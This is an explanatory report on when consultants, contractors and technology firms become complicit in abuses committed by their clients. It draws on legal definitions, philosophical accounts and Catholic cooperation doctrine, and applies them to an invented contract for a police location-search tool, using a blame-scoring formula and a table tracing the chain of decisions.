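# Complicity of Consultants, Contractors and Technology Firms in Harmful Projects

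## What it means for a supplier to be complicit

Complicity is responsibility for one's part in a wrong that someone else commits. The idea is old in criminal law, where a person who knowingly helps a murderer can be tried as well as the murderer. Since the late 1990s, lawyers, campaigners and UN officials have applied it to companies. In 1999 Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, proposed the Global Compact, a voluntary set of principles for business, and asked companies to make sure that they were not complicit in human rights abuses. Much of the early argument concerned oil and mining companies that worked alongside violent governments. The question of complicity also arises for firms that sell expertise, such as a consultancy that reorganises a detention service or a software company that supplies the service's database.

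In this report, a supplier is any consultant, contractor or technology firm that sells a service, tool or analysis, and the principal wrongdoer is the state or company that itself commits the wrong. Ruggie (2008), in *Clarifying the Concepts of “Sphere of influence” and “Complicity”*, a report he wrote as UN special representative on business and human rights, defined a company as complicit when it knowingly contributes to another's abuse of human rights. The UN Global Compact's *Principle Two* divides complicity into two elements. The company does something, or fails to do something, that helps another party carry out an abuse, and it knows that its conduct could provide that help. Help includes encouraging an abuse or lending it legitimacy.

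Neither element requires the supplier to want the abuse to happen. Clapham and Jerbi (2001) trace this point through the criminal cases in *Categories of Corporate Complicity in Human Rights Abuses*. They cite the English judge Patrick Devlin, who said that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder may care only about his profit and still be an aider and abettor. Like the gun seller, most suppliers in hard cases want the fee and would be content if the abuse never happened.

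People also use the word far more loosely. In 2006 the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, asked eight legal experts to work out when companies could face liability for helping in gross abuses. Their report, *Corporate Complicity & Legal Accountability* (2008), noted that in everyday speech a complicit company is one that has got caught up in something unacceptable, whether or not any court could act on it. The panel wanted people to keep using the loose sense, since public criticism can change what companies do. But anyone who hears the accusation then has to find out which sense the accuser means. Philosophers disagree over whether complicity requires a causal contribution or willing participation.

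### Helpers and partners

A supplier can help with a wrong or join in it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia distinguished the two in a 1998 judgment that Clapham and Jerbi discuss. An aider and abettor gives practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime, and knows that this assists the crime. A participant in a common design intentionally takes part in a joint criminal enterprise.

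A supplier can become more than an accomplice when it shares its client's wrongful purpose. The International Commission of Jurists panel gave the example of executives who want a local community gone because it is blocking a large development. They agree that government forces, notorious for their violence, will fly in on company helicopters and intimidate the community's leaders. If the soldiers then torture and kill, a court could hold the executives responsible for those crimes even if torture was not part of the plan. The panel added that the size of a company's contribution matters less once it shares the criminal aim. It matters a good deal when a firm only knows what its client will do, which makes the firm an accomplice at most.

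### An invented example

This case and its figures are invented. An interior ministry offers a software firm a three-year contract for a tool that links phone-location records to the national identity register, so that police can find wanted people. The ministry would run 10,000 searches a year, and a published report suggests that 300 of them would target journalists and organisers. If the firm declines, there is an 80% chance that a rival would supply the tool nine months later.

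If the other 9,700 searches a year are ordinary police work, the ministry is the principal wrongdoer in about 3 per cent of its searches, or 900 over the life of the contract. Nobody at the firm wants those 900 searches. If its sales team had pitched the tool as a way to track organisers, the firm would have begun to look like a partner.

### Advice, labour and tools

The form of a supplier's help matters little legally. The International Commission of Jurists panel listed advice, hired services and computer systems together as things that can contribute to an abuse. Suppliers do, however, differ in what they control and what they can see, and both affect how much others can fairly expect of them.

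Suppose the ministry hires a consultancy to recommend who should go on the search list. The consultants control what they advise, and they may well sit in the meetings where officials explain what they want, so they can learn of a bad purpose before anyone else outside the ministry. Their control ends when they hand over the recommendations, and they may never find out whom the police looked for.

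A contractor that staffs the search desk is in nearly the opposite position. It may have had no say in the policy, but its employees type in the names, and they can stop when a journalist's name appears. This is also the case where helping with a wrong is hardest to distinguish from committing it. The panel's example was a security company under contract to interrogate detainees in centres where the government uses torture. If the company's interrogators torture detainees, they are committing the wrong themselves.

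The software firm has most of its control before delivery, when its engineers decide what the tool can search and whether it keeps a log. How much the firm sees afterwards depends on the engineering choice of where to host the tool. If it runs on the ministry's own servers, the firm may see nothing, but if the firm hosts it, the firm could in principle review every search and switch the tool off. A technology firm's ignorance of how its client behaves is therefore partly of its own making, and a company that designed the system should face more scrutiny when it says it had no way of knowing than a company that wrote a memo about it.

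### Dual-use

Many of the things suppliers sell have both legitimate and harmful uses, and are usually called dual-use. The term traditionally contrasts civilian and military purposes. EU export law, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*, defines dual-use items as those, including software, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". That contrast does not cover the invented tool, because no army is involved and the same police force makes both the good searches and the bad ones. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) offer a wider definition that also includes security-critical technologies that someone could misuse to cause significant harm.

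EU law has a category closer to this case, the cyber-surveillance item, which is a dual-use item specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024), "specially designed" means that covert surveillance was the main purpose of the design, even if the item has other possible uses. Billing software, network security software and ordinary video cameras fall outside the category, although a system that combines cameras with artificial intelligence may fall within it. The invented tool also gains its surveillance capability by combining parts. It joins phone companies' location records with state identity registers, which lets an official find a named person without that person's knowledge. A lawyer would have to check the actual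 design, but the firm should expect the category to apply if it exports the tool from the EU.

In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, Forge (2009) argued that the mere possibility of a bad use isn't enough to make something dual-use, because almost anything would then qualify, even scissors, which people can use to stab each other. He proposed judging the actual risk and threat of misuse against a stated set of values, and accepted that the answer will change with time and place. Fertiliser that can go into a bomb may count as dual-use in a country with bombers but not elsewhere. Forge was writing about weapons, but his reasoning also applies to a search tool, which is less likely to be misused in a country where judges review every search.

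Even with a good definition, the supplier faces a hard judgement, because the good and bad uses often depend on the same function. The firm cannot remove the 300 searches by deleting a feature, since a search for a murder suspect differs from a search for a reporter only in the name the user types. The firm can therefore truthfully call its product legitimate while its critics truthfully call it an instrument of repression. The 3 per cent figure does little to settle the matter, because a small share of searches can cause most of the harm. The Council of the European Union lists arbitrary detention, torture and killing among the possible consequences of surveillance of journalists and activists.

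### Direct, beneficial and silent complicity

Clapham and Jerbi sorted accusations of complicity against companies into three kinds, which the Global Compact also uses. Direct complicity means knowingly assisting an abuse, for instance by helping a government force people off their land. Beneficial complicity means knowingly profiting from an abuse that someone else commits, as when security forces break up a peaceful protest outside a company's plant. Silent complicity means failing to raise systematic or continuous abuses with the authorities.

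Ruggie calls all complicity "indirect" because the company does not carry out the abuse itself. Other writers use "indirect" only when a company benefits from abuse or gives general support to a bad regime, so even "direct complicity" means helping with an abuse that someone else carries out.

Only direct complicity requires a causal contribution to the harm. Wettstein (2010) argues in *The Duty to Protect* that a company can deserve moral blame for benefiting even if it contributed nothing, because it treats the victims as a means to profit. He concedes that the legal case would be difficult, and Ruggie also thought that benefit alone was unlikely to bring liability. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission held companies to account for helping to design apartheid or knowingly selling it the means of repression, but it put firms that had merely prospered in the apartheid economy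 in a "different moral order".

Silence is the most disputed of the three forms of complicity. Wettstein argues that it counts as complicity only when it expresses approval, which requires the company to have enough influence over the wrongdoer for a protest to have some chance of working. A frightened villager who says nothing is therefore not complicit. He observes that the identity of the party matters a great deal in cases of silence, though it makes little difference when someone hands a torturer his equipment.

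The term "silent complicity" seems to cover two different things. International tribunals have convicted people who stood by in silence at the scene of a crime, where their rank made their presence an encouragement to the killers. Such silence contributes causally to the crime, so it belongs with direct complicity. Other silences have no effect. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* points out that keeping quiet is hard to classify as either a causal contribution or intentional participation, the two main accounts of complicity. The chart in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* lists people who condone a wrong, or consort with those who commit it, as non-contributors if they play no causal part in it. Silence that has no effect is probably better described as a breach of a duty to speak, where such a duty exists, than as participation in the abuse.

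For most suppliers the direct kind is the one that matters, because supplying is what they do. If the software firm signs and knows about the 300 searches, the accusation against it will be that it helped, and its fee adds little to that. The other kinds would fit a company that sold the ministry only payroll software. Such a company might gain from the arrests if the police had jailed the leaders of a strike at its own offices, and it might have the minister's ear and say nothing. (The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which came later, sort involvement differently, into causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it.)

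### Why the firm, and not only its staff

Some philosophers deny that a company can be to blame for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) quotes H. D. Lewis, who in 1948 called collective responsibility "barbarous", and R. S. Downie, who argued that collectives make no moral choices and so cannot have moral faults. On this view, only particular managers and engineers could be to blame for the ministry's tool, if anyone is.

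*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) discusses the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank after leaving Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company sloppy at every level, yet nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the deaths. List argues that a shortfall of individual blame does not prove that the company was to blame, since some disasters are nobody's fault. He sets three conditions for holding any entity responsible. It must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on those judgements, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and have control over what it chooses. A crowd of pedestrians meets none of these conditions, but a company with a board, a legal department and a procedure for approving contracts can meet all three.

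His example of a three-judge court shows how a group's decision can differ from the views of its members, and the same can happen at the software firm. Suppose a committee of three will approve the contract only if the searches are lawful, the tool's log would expose misuse, and the ministry would act on that evidence. Each member doubts a different one of these conditions. If the committee votes on each condition separately, all three pass by two to one and the firm signs, although each member would have refused if deciding alone. The firm still seems answerable for the signature, because it made the decision through a procedure that it could have designed differently.

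In List's view, individual staff are still responsible for the parts they knowingly play in carrying out, authorising or designing what the group does. The supplier itself can be held responsible for a contract if it had the information and could have said no. Critics may be right that a company cannot be guilty as a person is, because it has no consciousness, but this kind of responsibility does not require a guilty mind. The International Criminal Court can try company officials but not companies, whereas civil courts can hold either liable.

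### Blame afterwards, guidance beforehand

A judge or journalist who asks whether a supplier was complicit is assessing past conduct. An abuse must have occurred, even if no court has convicted the principal wrongdoer, and the answer depends on what the firm did and what it knew or should have known at the time. Before signing the contract, the firm's directors have only an estimate of 300 searches, from a report that may be wrong, and must decide what to do about it.

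Ruggie wrote mainly for people in the directors' position. He treated avoiding complicity as part of human rights due diligence, a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people connected with its business. He admitted that diligence does not guarantee protection from lawsuits or accusations. The International Commission of Jurists panel also framed its tests as conduct that a prudent company should avoid. A prudent company stays well clear of legal liability, so it may have good reason to turn down work even if no court would punish it for accepting.

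The two inquiries can give different answers about the same contract. A firm that checked carefully but was deceived by its client may deserve no blame, though it would have been right to refuse had it known the truth. If another firm ignores the report and the ministry happens never to search for a journalist, there is no abuse for that firm to be complicit in, but its directors still decided badly. Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* that contributing to another's wrong remains wrong in itself but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. If so, the directors cannot decide whether to sign just by establishing that they would be complicit.

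## Choosing a test of complicity

The directors need to know what would make the firm complicit before they can ask whether helping would be justified. Three tests are worth considering. The philosopher Christopher Kutz asks whether someone intentionally took part in what a group did. Lepora and Goodin ask whether someone knowingly contributed to another's wrong. Catholic moral theologians ask whether the helper intended any of the wrong and, if not, whether the helper had a good enough reason for helping. A firm that builds a tool expressly to hunt organisers is complicit under all three tests. The tests give different results for the more usual firm, which sells a general tool and prefers not to think about the 300 searches a year that target journalists and organisers.

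### Taking part in what a group does

Kutz began with wrongs that no single person seems to commit. Lawson (2011), in *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, illustrates the problem with three people who conspire to stab a victim, each landing one blow. If any two of the blows would have killed the victim but one would not, no attacker's blow was enough to kill or needed for the death. Judged only by what each person caused, all three committed assault but none killed the victim. Kutz's own example was the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, where so many aircraft took part that, in his view, no single crew made a difference to the result.

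In *Complicity* (2000), Kutz proposed the Complicity Principle, under which anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong that a group commits is accountable for the whole of it, "independently of the actual difference I make". Taking part requires an intention to do one's share of a collective act, meaning whatever task one ought to perform if the group is to reach its common goal. The members' goals must overlap, but the members need not coordinate closely or even desire the outcome. Kutz deliberately kept these conditions weak so that the principle would cover people who say they were only doing their job, and crime syndicates that divide the work so that nobody sees all of it.

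Kutz tried the principle on a company that sells land mines to countries at war. The vice-president for sales has to promote the mines, so she cannot separate herself from their use. The engineer is a harder case. If we describe him as making control modules, he is working towards the company's goal but does not intend to supply mines for foreign wars. Kutz still held him accountable, but less so than the vice-president, and he held the shipping clerk less accountable than the engineer.

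The invented software firm raises the same difficulty. It clearly shares the ministry's goal of giving the police a working search tool, but not the goal of tracking organisers. The verdict depends on how the goal is described, and the principle doesn't settle which description to use. Kutz excused motorists from accountability for climate change because none of them has it as a goal. That excuse doesn't fully apply to the firm, since officials do aim at those 300 searches a year, but the firm can say with some justification that it never shared that aim.

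Lawson thinks Kutz excuses the motorists too easily. Under his modified principle, people are accountable if they knowingly contribute to a harm that results from everyone's combined contributions, whether or not anyone intended it. The software firm is therefore accountable as soon as it knows about the searches. Lawson limits the principle to people who actually know that they are contributing, although he sees merit in extending it to what they ought to know. Without that extension, a firm could avoid accountability by not reading the published report, even though the principle is meant to hold more people accountable.

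Another worry is that Kutz's principle spreads accountability too far. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, imagines a man, Manu, who overhears his workmates planning a game of rugby in the park. To clear the pitch for them, he shouts at picnickers, kicks their plates aside and spits in their salad. On her reading of Kutz, the workmates become accountable for Manu's behaviour because he was serving their goal. This objection matters to suppliers because a large government project can involve a dozen contractors who never meet. If one of them bribes an official to keep the project going, the others do not seem answerable for the bribe just because they all wanted the project to succeed.

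Lawford-Smith considers a narrower version, in which a participant answers for the group's act but the group does not answer for everything the participant does. She still sees a problem, because Kutz's principle concerns *our* ends, meaning those of a group we belong to. Shoppers who buy sweatshop clothes do not belong to the company that runs the sweatshop. A software supplier is more involved than a shopper, but it too is mostly helping with someone else's ends.

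### Contributing from outside

Lepora and Goodin criticise Kutz for blurring participation with contribution. For example, someone who gives a Boy Scout money for his troop's project contributes to the project without joining the troop. In their view, contributing is enough for complicity, provided the contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental and the contributor knows both that the act contributes and that what the other party is doing is wrong. A contributor who did not know these things can still be complicit if they could and should have found out. A person who meets these conditions has "a case to answer", but may have a good answer.

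A contributor can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin imagine a wife who drugs her husband so that he will sleep while she sees her lover. A doctor who knows her plan prescribes the drugs because she offers him a huge sum. He would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, so he does not share her purpose at all, yet he is clearly complicit. A firm that collects a flat licence fee from the ministry is in much the same position. If it supplies the tool, it has a case to answer, whether it read the report about the searches or carelessly failed to.

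This test treats most tool-builders as helpers, but some may be joint wrongdoers. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, classes a researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm as a contributor to later harm. It classes consultants who customise and install a biometric database, so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people, as co-principals, meaning people who commit the wrong jointly. That seems too harsh unless the consultants planned the tracking with the regime. Lepora and Goodin reserve the term for people whose acts are part of the wrong itself, and installing a database does not yet track anyone. The software firm looks like a contributor because its tool is general.

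### Whether complicity needs a cause

Kutz thinks people can be complicit without making any causal contribution, whereas Lepora and Goodin require a contribution that is at least potentially causal. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Lepora and Goodin judge a contribution by what someone could have expected when making it. They call a contribution potentially essential if the wrong would depend on it in at least one way events might reasonably go. A back-up assassin who never fires has still made such a contribution, since the first assassin's gun might have jammed.

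They use the same idea for cases in which more people contribute than the harm requires. When four marksmen in a firing squad hit the victim's heart at the same moment, none makes the difference, but any of them would have if the other guns had failed. On Dresden, they point out that each crew in an ordinary bombing raid usually kills some people whom no other crew would have killed. They also suggest that the crews' actions together constituted the firebombing, which would make the crews joint wrongdoers rather than accomplices.

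Lawson reports two objections to Kutz from philosophers who give causation more weight. Margaret Gilbert objected that, on a strong reading, the principle would let us blame any single bomber for the destruction of the whole city. Tracy Isaacs argued that nobody can be responsible for taking part in a collective action that never happens. Lawson replies that causal contribution poorly explains who is more to blame. The land-mine company needs its shipping clerk as much as its vice-president, since someone must ship the mines to buyers, and the clerk may work far longer hours, but most people blame the vice-president more. Lawson would therefore look first at the kind of role a person has, especially how far it commits them to the harmful outcome, and only then at how much they did within it. He adds that someone who joins a genocide but fails to kill anyone is still to blame for participating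 when others carry it out.

The point about the clerk is an objection to measuring blame by causal contribution alone. It does not apply to Lepora and Goodin, who also count a person's part in the planning and any shared purpose. On their account, the failed killer is a potential contributor if her efforts had some chance of success. Their test and Kutz's still differ over help that could never have had an effect. Suppose a firm wants the organisers caught and sends the ministry a tool that cannot run on any computer the ministry owns. On Kutz's test, the firm may be accountable for the arrests the ministry then makes by other means, whereas Lepora and Goodin would have to blame the firm for something other than complicity. Such cases must be rare among paid contracts.

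For suppliers, then, whether knowledge is enough matters more than whether causation is necessary. Courts disagree about a similar question, whether an accomplice must intend to further a crime or need only know of it. A review of Gregory Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* criticizes Kutz for mixing the puzzles of complicity with those of group agency too early. The reviewer would start with one wrongdoer and one helper, and considers the key question to be what counts as contributing. The software contract has roughly that form, with one ministry and one firm.

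### Formal and material cooperation

The Catholic doctrine is much older. Theologians have classified ways of helping a wrongdoer since the thirteenth century, and Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787) gave the doctrine its standard statement. *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?* (Farrell, 2019) sets out its rules. Formal cooperation, in which the helper's will joins the wrongdoer's, is always wrong. Material cooperation, in which the helper does something acceptable in itself that the wrongdoer exploits, can be permissible if the helper has a just reason. That reason must be stronger the graver the wrong is and the more closely the help is connected with it.

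Many writers take formal cooperation to mean sharing the wrongdoer's overall aim. Farrell thinks this is too narrow, because the people Liguori gave as examples of formal cooperators were acting out of fear of death or severe punishment. In Farrell's modern example, a car executive orders his staff to install defeat devices, which hide how much a vehicle pollutes, partly because he enjoys breaking the law. A subordinate dislikes the order but installs the devices to keep her job. She doesn't share his pleasure in breaking the law, but she intends what he ordered, so her cooperation is formal. Colleagues in marketing who help sell the cars without knowing about the devices cooperate only materially.

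A supplier applying this distinction should read the contract's specification closely. If the ministry asks for a watch list of organisers, an engineer who builds it cooperates formally, however reluctant she is, and no benefit from the rest of the project can justify it. If the ministry asks for a tool that finds people, the firm's cooperation is material, and the directors have to show that their reason is weighty enough. Describing the sale blandly is not enough to make the cooperation material. Farrell, for instance, denies that unscrupulous weapons sales to an oppressive regime are material cooperation, because such sales are wrong in themselves.

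Help can also be proximate or remote. People usually decide which by counting the causes between the help and the harm, but Farrell, drawing on Thomas Aquinas, argues that counting works only when the later causes lie outside the helper's purpose. If you light a candle to read by and someone else uses it to light a stove, your contribution to lighting the stove is remote. An architect may never visit the building site, yet contributes more to the house than the hammers do, because the builders are carrying out the architect's design. A consultancy that writes the ministry's policy on whom to search for is more like the architect than like the person who lit the candle.

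Scholars dispute whether the doctrine can handle harms that arise from a whole market. Albino Barrera, a Catholic ethicist, argued in a 2011 book that it could not, because such harms build up from countless separate transactions that nobody coordinates. In one of his examples, a single reckless borrower has no effect on a currency, but enough of them can weaken it. Barrera adapted an idea from Kutz and proposed that people who trade in a market have a "quasi-participatory" intent to profit from its structures and keep them going, which makes them complicit in the resulting harms.

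Farrell replies that this would make everyone equally responsible, however carefully they trade. He argues that reckless borrowing is already wrong without any theory of complicity. For acceptable transactions, he thinks the old requirement of a proportionate reason achieves everything Barrera wants from the new intent, without blaming people for harms they could not foresee. He also dismisses Barrera's complaint that the doctrine depends on a wider ethical theory, because all applied ethics does.

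They also disagree about what a blameless helper owes. In *Corporate Complicity in Economic Wrongdoing or in Collective Harms*, Barrera turns Liguori's conditions into questions for a firm. A firm is to blame for going ahead if it could reach its goals, or come close, without the harm. A supermarket with plenty of other suppliers, for example, has no excuse for buying from a meat plant that keeps breaking health and labour rules. If there is no such alternative, the firm must meet Liguori's conditions. Even then, it usually has to reduce the harm it foresees, and deserves blame if it does not. Farrell rejects a similar duty that appears in Barrera's book. He agrees that people should help those whom markets hurt, but he thinks the reason is human solidarity and that calling it liability wrongly implies fault.

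Farrell is persuasive about shoppers, who cannot trace the history of everything they buy. His argument does less to excuse the software firm, which has one client, one tool and a published warning about who will suffer. A firm that foresees harm to particular people and goes ahead for its own profit seems to owe them more than a bystander does, even if it has good reasons. The dispute would matter more for a company that sold the same location data to thousands of buyers and could not tell which of them were dangerous.

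### Which test to use

Lepora and Goodin's test is the best starting point for most suppliers. It covers firms that are paid well and indifferent to the result, it doesn't reward firms for avoiding information, and it doesn't require deciding whether a contractor belongs to the group it serves. Its drawback is that the threshold is very low, so there may be a weak case against even the company that supplies the ministry's electricity. Hugo Slim, in his review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, describes the low threshold as deliberate, since it should make organisations notice their involvement before it becomes hard to undo. He also expects some readers to find the approach too liberal or too concerned with consequences.

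Those readers may prefer the Catholic doctrine, which forbids some help outright. Lepora and Goodin would allow an engineer to build the watch list if that were the only way to prevent something worse, but on Farrell's account she must not build it even then. A firm can use Lepora and Goodin's test for the contract as a whole and still hold that its staff should refuse a task that itself constitutes the wrong. Kutz's principle is most useful in a consortium where each contractor says its share was too small to matter.

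### Putting numbers on blame

Whether a firm is complicit and how much blame it deserves are separate questions. For Lepora and Goodin, blame depends on four things: how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purposes. This blame is *pro tanto*, meaning that it does not yet account for any good the help might also do.

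The badness of a wrong does not depend on how blameworthy the person who commits it is. Lepora and Goodin illustrate this with Sam, who threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame. If Sam's blame depended on Jim's, Sam would be blamed too little. Likewise, the software firm would be no less blameworthy if the official typing a journalist's name were a frightened junior.

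Responsibility depends on how freely the helper acted and on what the helper knew, or should have known, about the contribution and the wrong. If any of these is missing altogether, responsibility is zero. The size of the contribution depends on its proximity, how hard it is to reverse, whether the helper made the plan or merely followed it, how actively the helper adjusts to keep the plan working, and how central the contribution is. Lepora and Goodin define centrality as the proportion of all the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. A likely rival supplier therefore lowers the firm's centrality, though not to zero.

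Lepora and Goodin apply these distinctions to the refugee camps set up outside Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. The forces that had carried out the genocide took control of the camps, diverted aid and used the refugees as human shields. The decisive contribution was the original arrangement of the camps, because the abuse could not have worked as it did if militias had been separated from civilians. Supplying food and water during the cholera epidemic was a potentially essential contribution only if the militias diverted that aid and might have needed it for military purposes. By the same reasoning, an early decision about who can search the ministry's database could be a larger contribution than years of routine maintenance.

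*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* writes the relation between the factors as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The table applies the test to the invented contract, using illustrative scores. Responsibility is high because the firm signs freely and has read the report. Contribution is medium because the tool is useful but the ministry could probably get it elsewhere.

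| Situation | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat licence fee | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Fee per person found, counted as shared purpose | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
| Fee per person found, counted as a larger contribution | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Firm coerced into supplying the tool | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With a flat fee, the firm scores zero for shared purpose, as did the doctor who hoped his customer would lose her prescription. If it is paid per person found, it gains each time the police locate someone, including a journalist, which is a reason to give it some score for shared purpose. But the firm still does not want to silence anyone, and an assessor could reasonably say that the fee only makes it work harder to improve the tool. The assessor would then count the fee under contribution, and blame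 would rise to 0.43 instead of 0.63. The formula does not specify which reading to use, although the choice matters more here than any small adjustment to the scores.

The zero for coercion fits a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. A ministry that threatens to cancel the firm's other contracts applies much weaker pressure, which would lower the firm's responsibility somewhat but hardly remove it. A zero also doesn't make the act right. Liguori could call help given in fear of death formal cooperation, and therefore wrong, while Lepora and Goodin don't blame the person who gave it. These verdicts are consistent because Liguori's is about the act and theirs is about the person.

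#### Are the scores more than rankings?

Most people who score a contract this way will only be ranking, putting a worse wrong above a lesser one without knowing how much worse it is. Rankings are not enough for multiplication, because two assessors can rank every factor identically and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose the firm has a second offer, with the same responsibility of 0.9, a badness of 0.5 and a contribution of 0.7. Its blame comes to about 0.32, less than the ministry contract's 0.36. Another assessor agrees that the firm would contribute more to the second project but scores the two contributions 0.4 and 0.9 instead of 0.5 and 0.7. The ministry's contract then comes to 0.29 and the second offer to 0.41, so the second offer looks worse.

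To avoid this, a badness score of 0.8 would have to mean twice as bad as 0.4, and likewise for the other factors. Centrality might meet that standard, since it is built from probabilities, but nobody has a unit for the badness of jailing a reporter. Adding shared purpose makes scoring harder, because the assessor must also decide how much wanting a wrong counts relative to contributing to it. The summary sets the top score for contribution at 1 but gives the top score for shared purpose only as "max", so the relative weight of the two parts is unspecified.

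Some conclusions don't depend on the exact scores. If one contract scores at least as high as another on every factor, it is at least as blameworthy. A firm gets no blame if it has no responsibility, but it can get a lot of blame even if it has no shared purpose. Slim calls the framework "a bit clunky" but expects it to help people think through their predicament. That is a fair assessment, because a board will learn more from arguing about why it chose 0.5 for contribution than from comparing 0.36 with 0.32.

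#### Why doesn't badness affect shared purpose?

The formula multiplies contribution by badness, but not shared purpose. For a firm with a responsibility of 0.9 and a shared purpose of 0.3, shared purpose therefore adds 0.27 to its blame whether its client is torturing prisoners or overcharging for parking. Suppose a contractor with the same responsibility keenly wants the parking scheme to succeed, and that badness is 0.05, contribution 0.5 and shared purpose 0.5. The formula gives the contractor a blame of 0.47, which wrongly places it above the software firm that knowingly helps to track journalists.

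Lepora and Goodin hold that acting on a wrongful purpose is blameworthy in itself, whether or not anyone else shares it. This would explain why the size of the contribution does not reduce the penalty for shared purpose. It does not explain why badness is left out of that penalty, since wanting torture is surely worse than wanting an overcharge. An assessor could build badness into the score for shared purpose, but the summary bases that score on how far the purposes overlap, how strong they are and how much they guide the helper. Multiplying both parts by badness would be simpler. The parking contractor's score would then fall to about 0.05, and the score for the software firm paid per person found would be 0.58.

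The formula also gives a positive score to someone who shares a wrongful purpose but contributes nothing. Lepora and Goodin do not count such a person as complicit, so an assessor should apply their minimum conditions before calculating a score.

#### Published criticisms

The published exchange about the book focused on its hardest example, the doctor who treats a prisoner between sessions of torture. Lepora and Millum, in *The Tortured Patient*, had argued that a doctor should sometimes accept complicity in torture to treat someone who needs care, and the book holds that the doctor should respect the patient's wishes. Henry Shue, in *Complicity and torture* (2017), was persuaded that contributing to a wrong without sharing its purpose can sometimes be right, but he doubted that the doctor could meet the conditions, since the victim may no longer be able to make decisions. Torturers who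 rely on disorientation will not let one doctor get to know a prisoner, so the doctor can hardly learn what the prisoner wants. Even a doctor who knew would have no room to act independently under the regime's control.

In their reply, Lepora and Goodin accepted the cautions. They noted that when patients cannot consent, doctors normally turn to the family, the patient's best interests or what most patients would want, and that none of these is available during torture. Calain was milder in *Response to 'On Complicity and Compromise' by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin*. He praised the book's precision and remarked that readers new to humanitarian ethics might be disconcerted to see aid work used to illustrate complicity.

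Shue's objections do not refute the formula, but they apply with some force to suppliers. The software firm may say that journalists are better off with its tool, which keeps a log, than with a rival's. But it has probably not asked any journalists, and it may be unable to help them once the ministry controls the servers.

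## Judging how close the supplier's work is to the harm

Proximity means how few independent choices by other people stand between a supplier's work and the harm. When a company's own guards beat a protester, no one else's decision stands between the company and the injury. If police officers commit the beating, the company that sold them their uniforms is much further from it, because many people in between could have acted differently. Lepora and Goodin treat proximity as one of the things that determine the size of a contribution, but a board still has to work it out for an actual contract.

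The International Commission of Jurists panel used "proximity" more broadly, to cover whether a company operates near the abuse, whether it has a joint venture with the wrongdoer, and how often their people talk. These facts are good evidence of what a company knows and whom it can influence, but they are a poor guide to what its work does. A payroll company's chief executive may have lunch with the minister every week, while a company that hosts the ministry's search tool on another continent may never have met anyone there, even though the police use that tool to find the people they arrest. The panel itself said that a company can be liable without having any presence near the abuse.

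### Tracing the chain

An assessor can trace the chain in four steps:

1. Name the person who suffers and the injury.
2. Work backwards from the injury to the supplier's work, and list each decision that had to go a particular way.
3. Write down who makes each decision and whether that person could realistically decide otherwise.
4. Note whether the supplier could still stop or reverse its part at that point.

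The first step matters because nobody can trace a chain to something as general as "repression" or "harm to society". Suppose that, in the invented contract, the police use the tool to find a union organiser, then arrest her and beat her in custody. The table shows each link in the chain, starting with the firm.

| Decision | Who makes it | Can the firm still stop or reverse its part? |
|---|---|---|
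| Let users search by name without entering a warrant number | The firm's engineers | Yes, by changing the design |
| Sign the contract and deliver the tool | The firm's directors | Yes, until delivery |
| Connect the phone companies' records | Ministry officials and phone companies | Only if the firm's engineers do the connecting |
| Allow searches for organisers | Ministry officials | Only if the contract forbids such searches |
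| Type in the organiser's name | A police analyst | Yes if the firm hosts the tool, otherwise no |
| Send officers to arrest her | A police commander | No |
| Beat her | Officers in custody | No |

Other people make five of these seven decisions, but not all five do much to distance the firm from the beating. If the law compels the phone companies to hand over their records, they have little choice, and an analyst who works through a list from his superiors has only slightly more. The officials who allow the search, the commander who orders the arrest and the officers who beat her all choose fairly freely.

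How close the firm's work is to the harm depends on which injury is being judged. Only two of those choices come between the firm's work and the arrest. If the injury is that the state secretly learned where she was, it is complete as soon as the analyst runs the search, and the only free choice in between is the officials' decision to allow it. A firm may therefore be right that it is remote from torture and still be very close to unlawful surveillance.

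Counting decisions is unreliable because anyone can lengthen a chain by dividing it into smaller pieces. If the ministry's lawyer approves the search policy, a deputy minister signs it and a secretary circulates it, the firm appears to be three decisions further from the harm. It is better to treat decisions that one body makes for one purpose as a single choice. Decisions that merely carry out the supplier's own design should not count. Farrell's example of the architect, who contributes more to a house than the hammers do, supports this exclusion. Physical events don't count either. When a bridge falls on a motorist because of an engineer's mistake, the collapse adds no decision to the chain, even if it happens months later.

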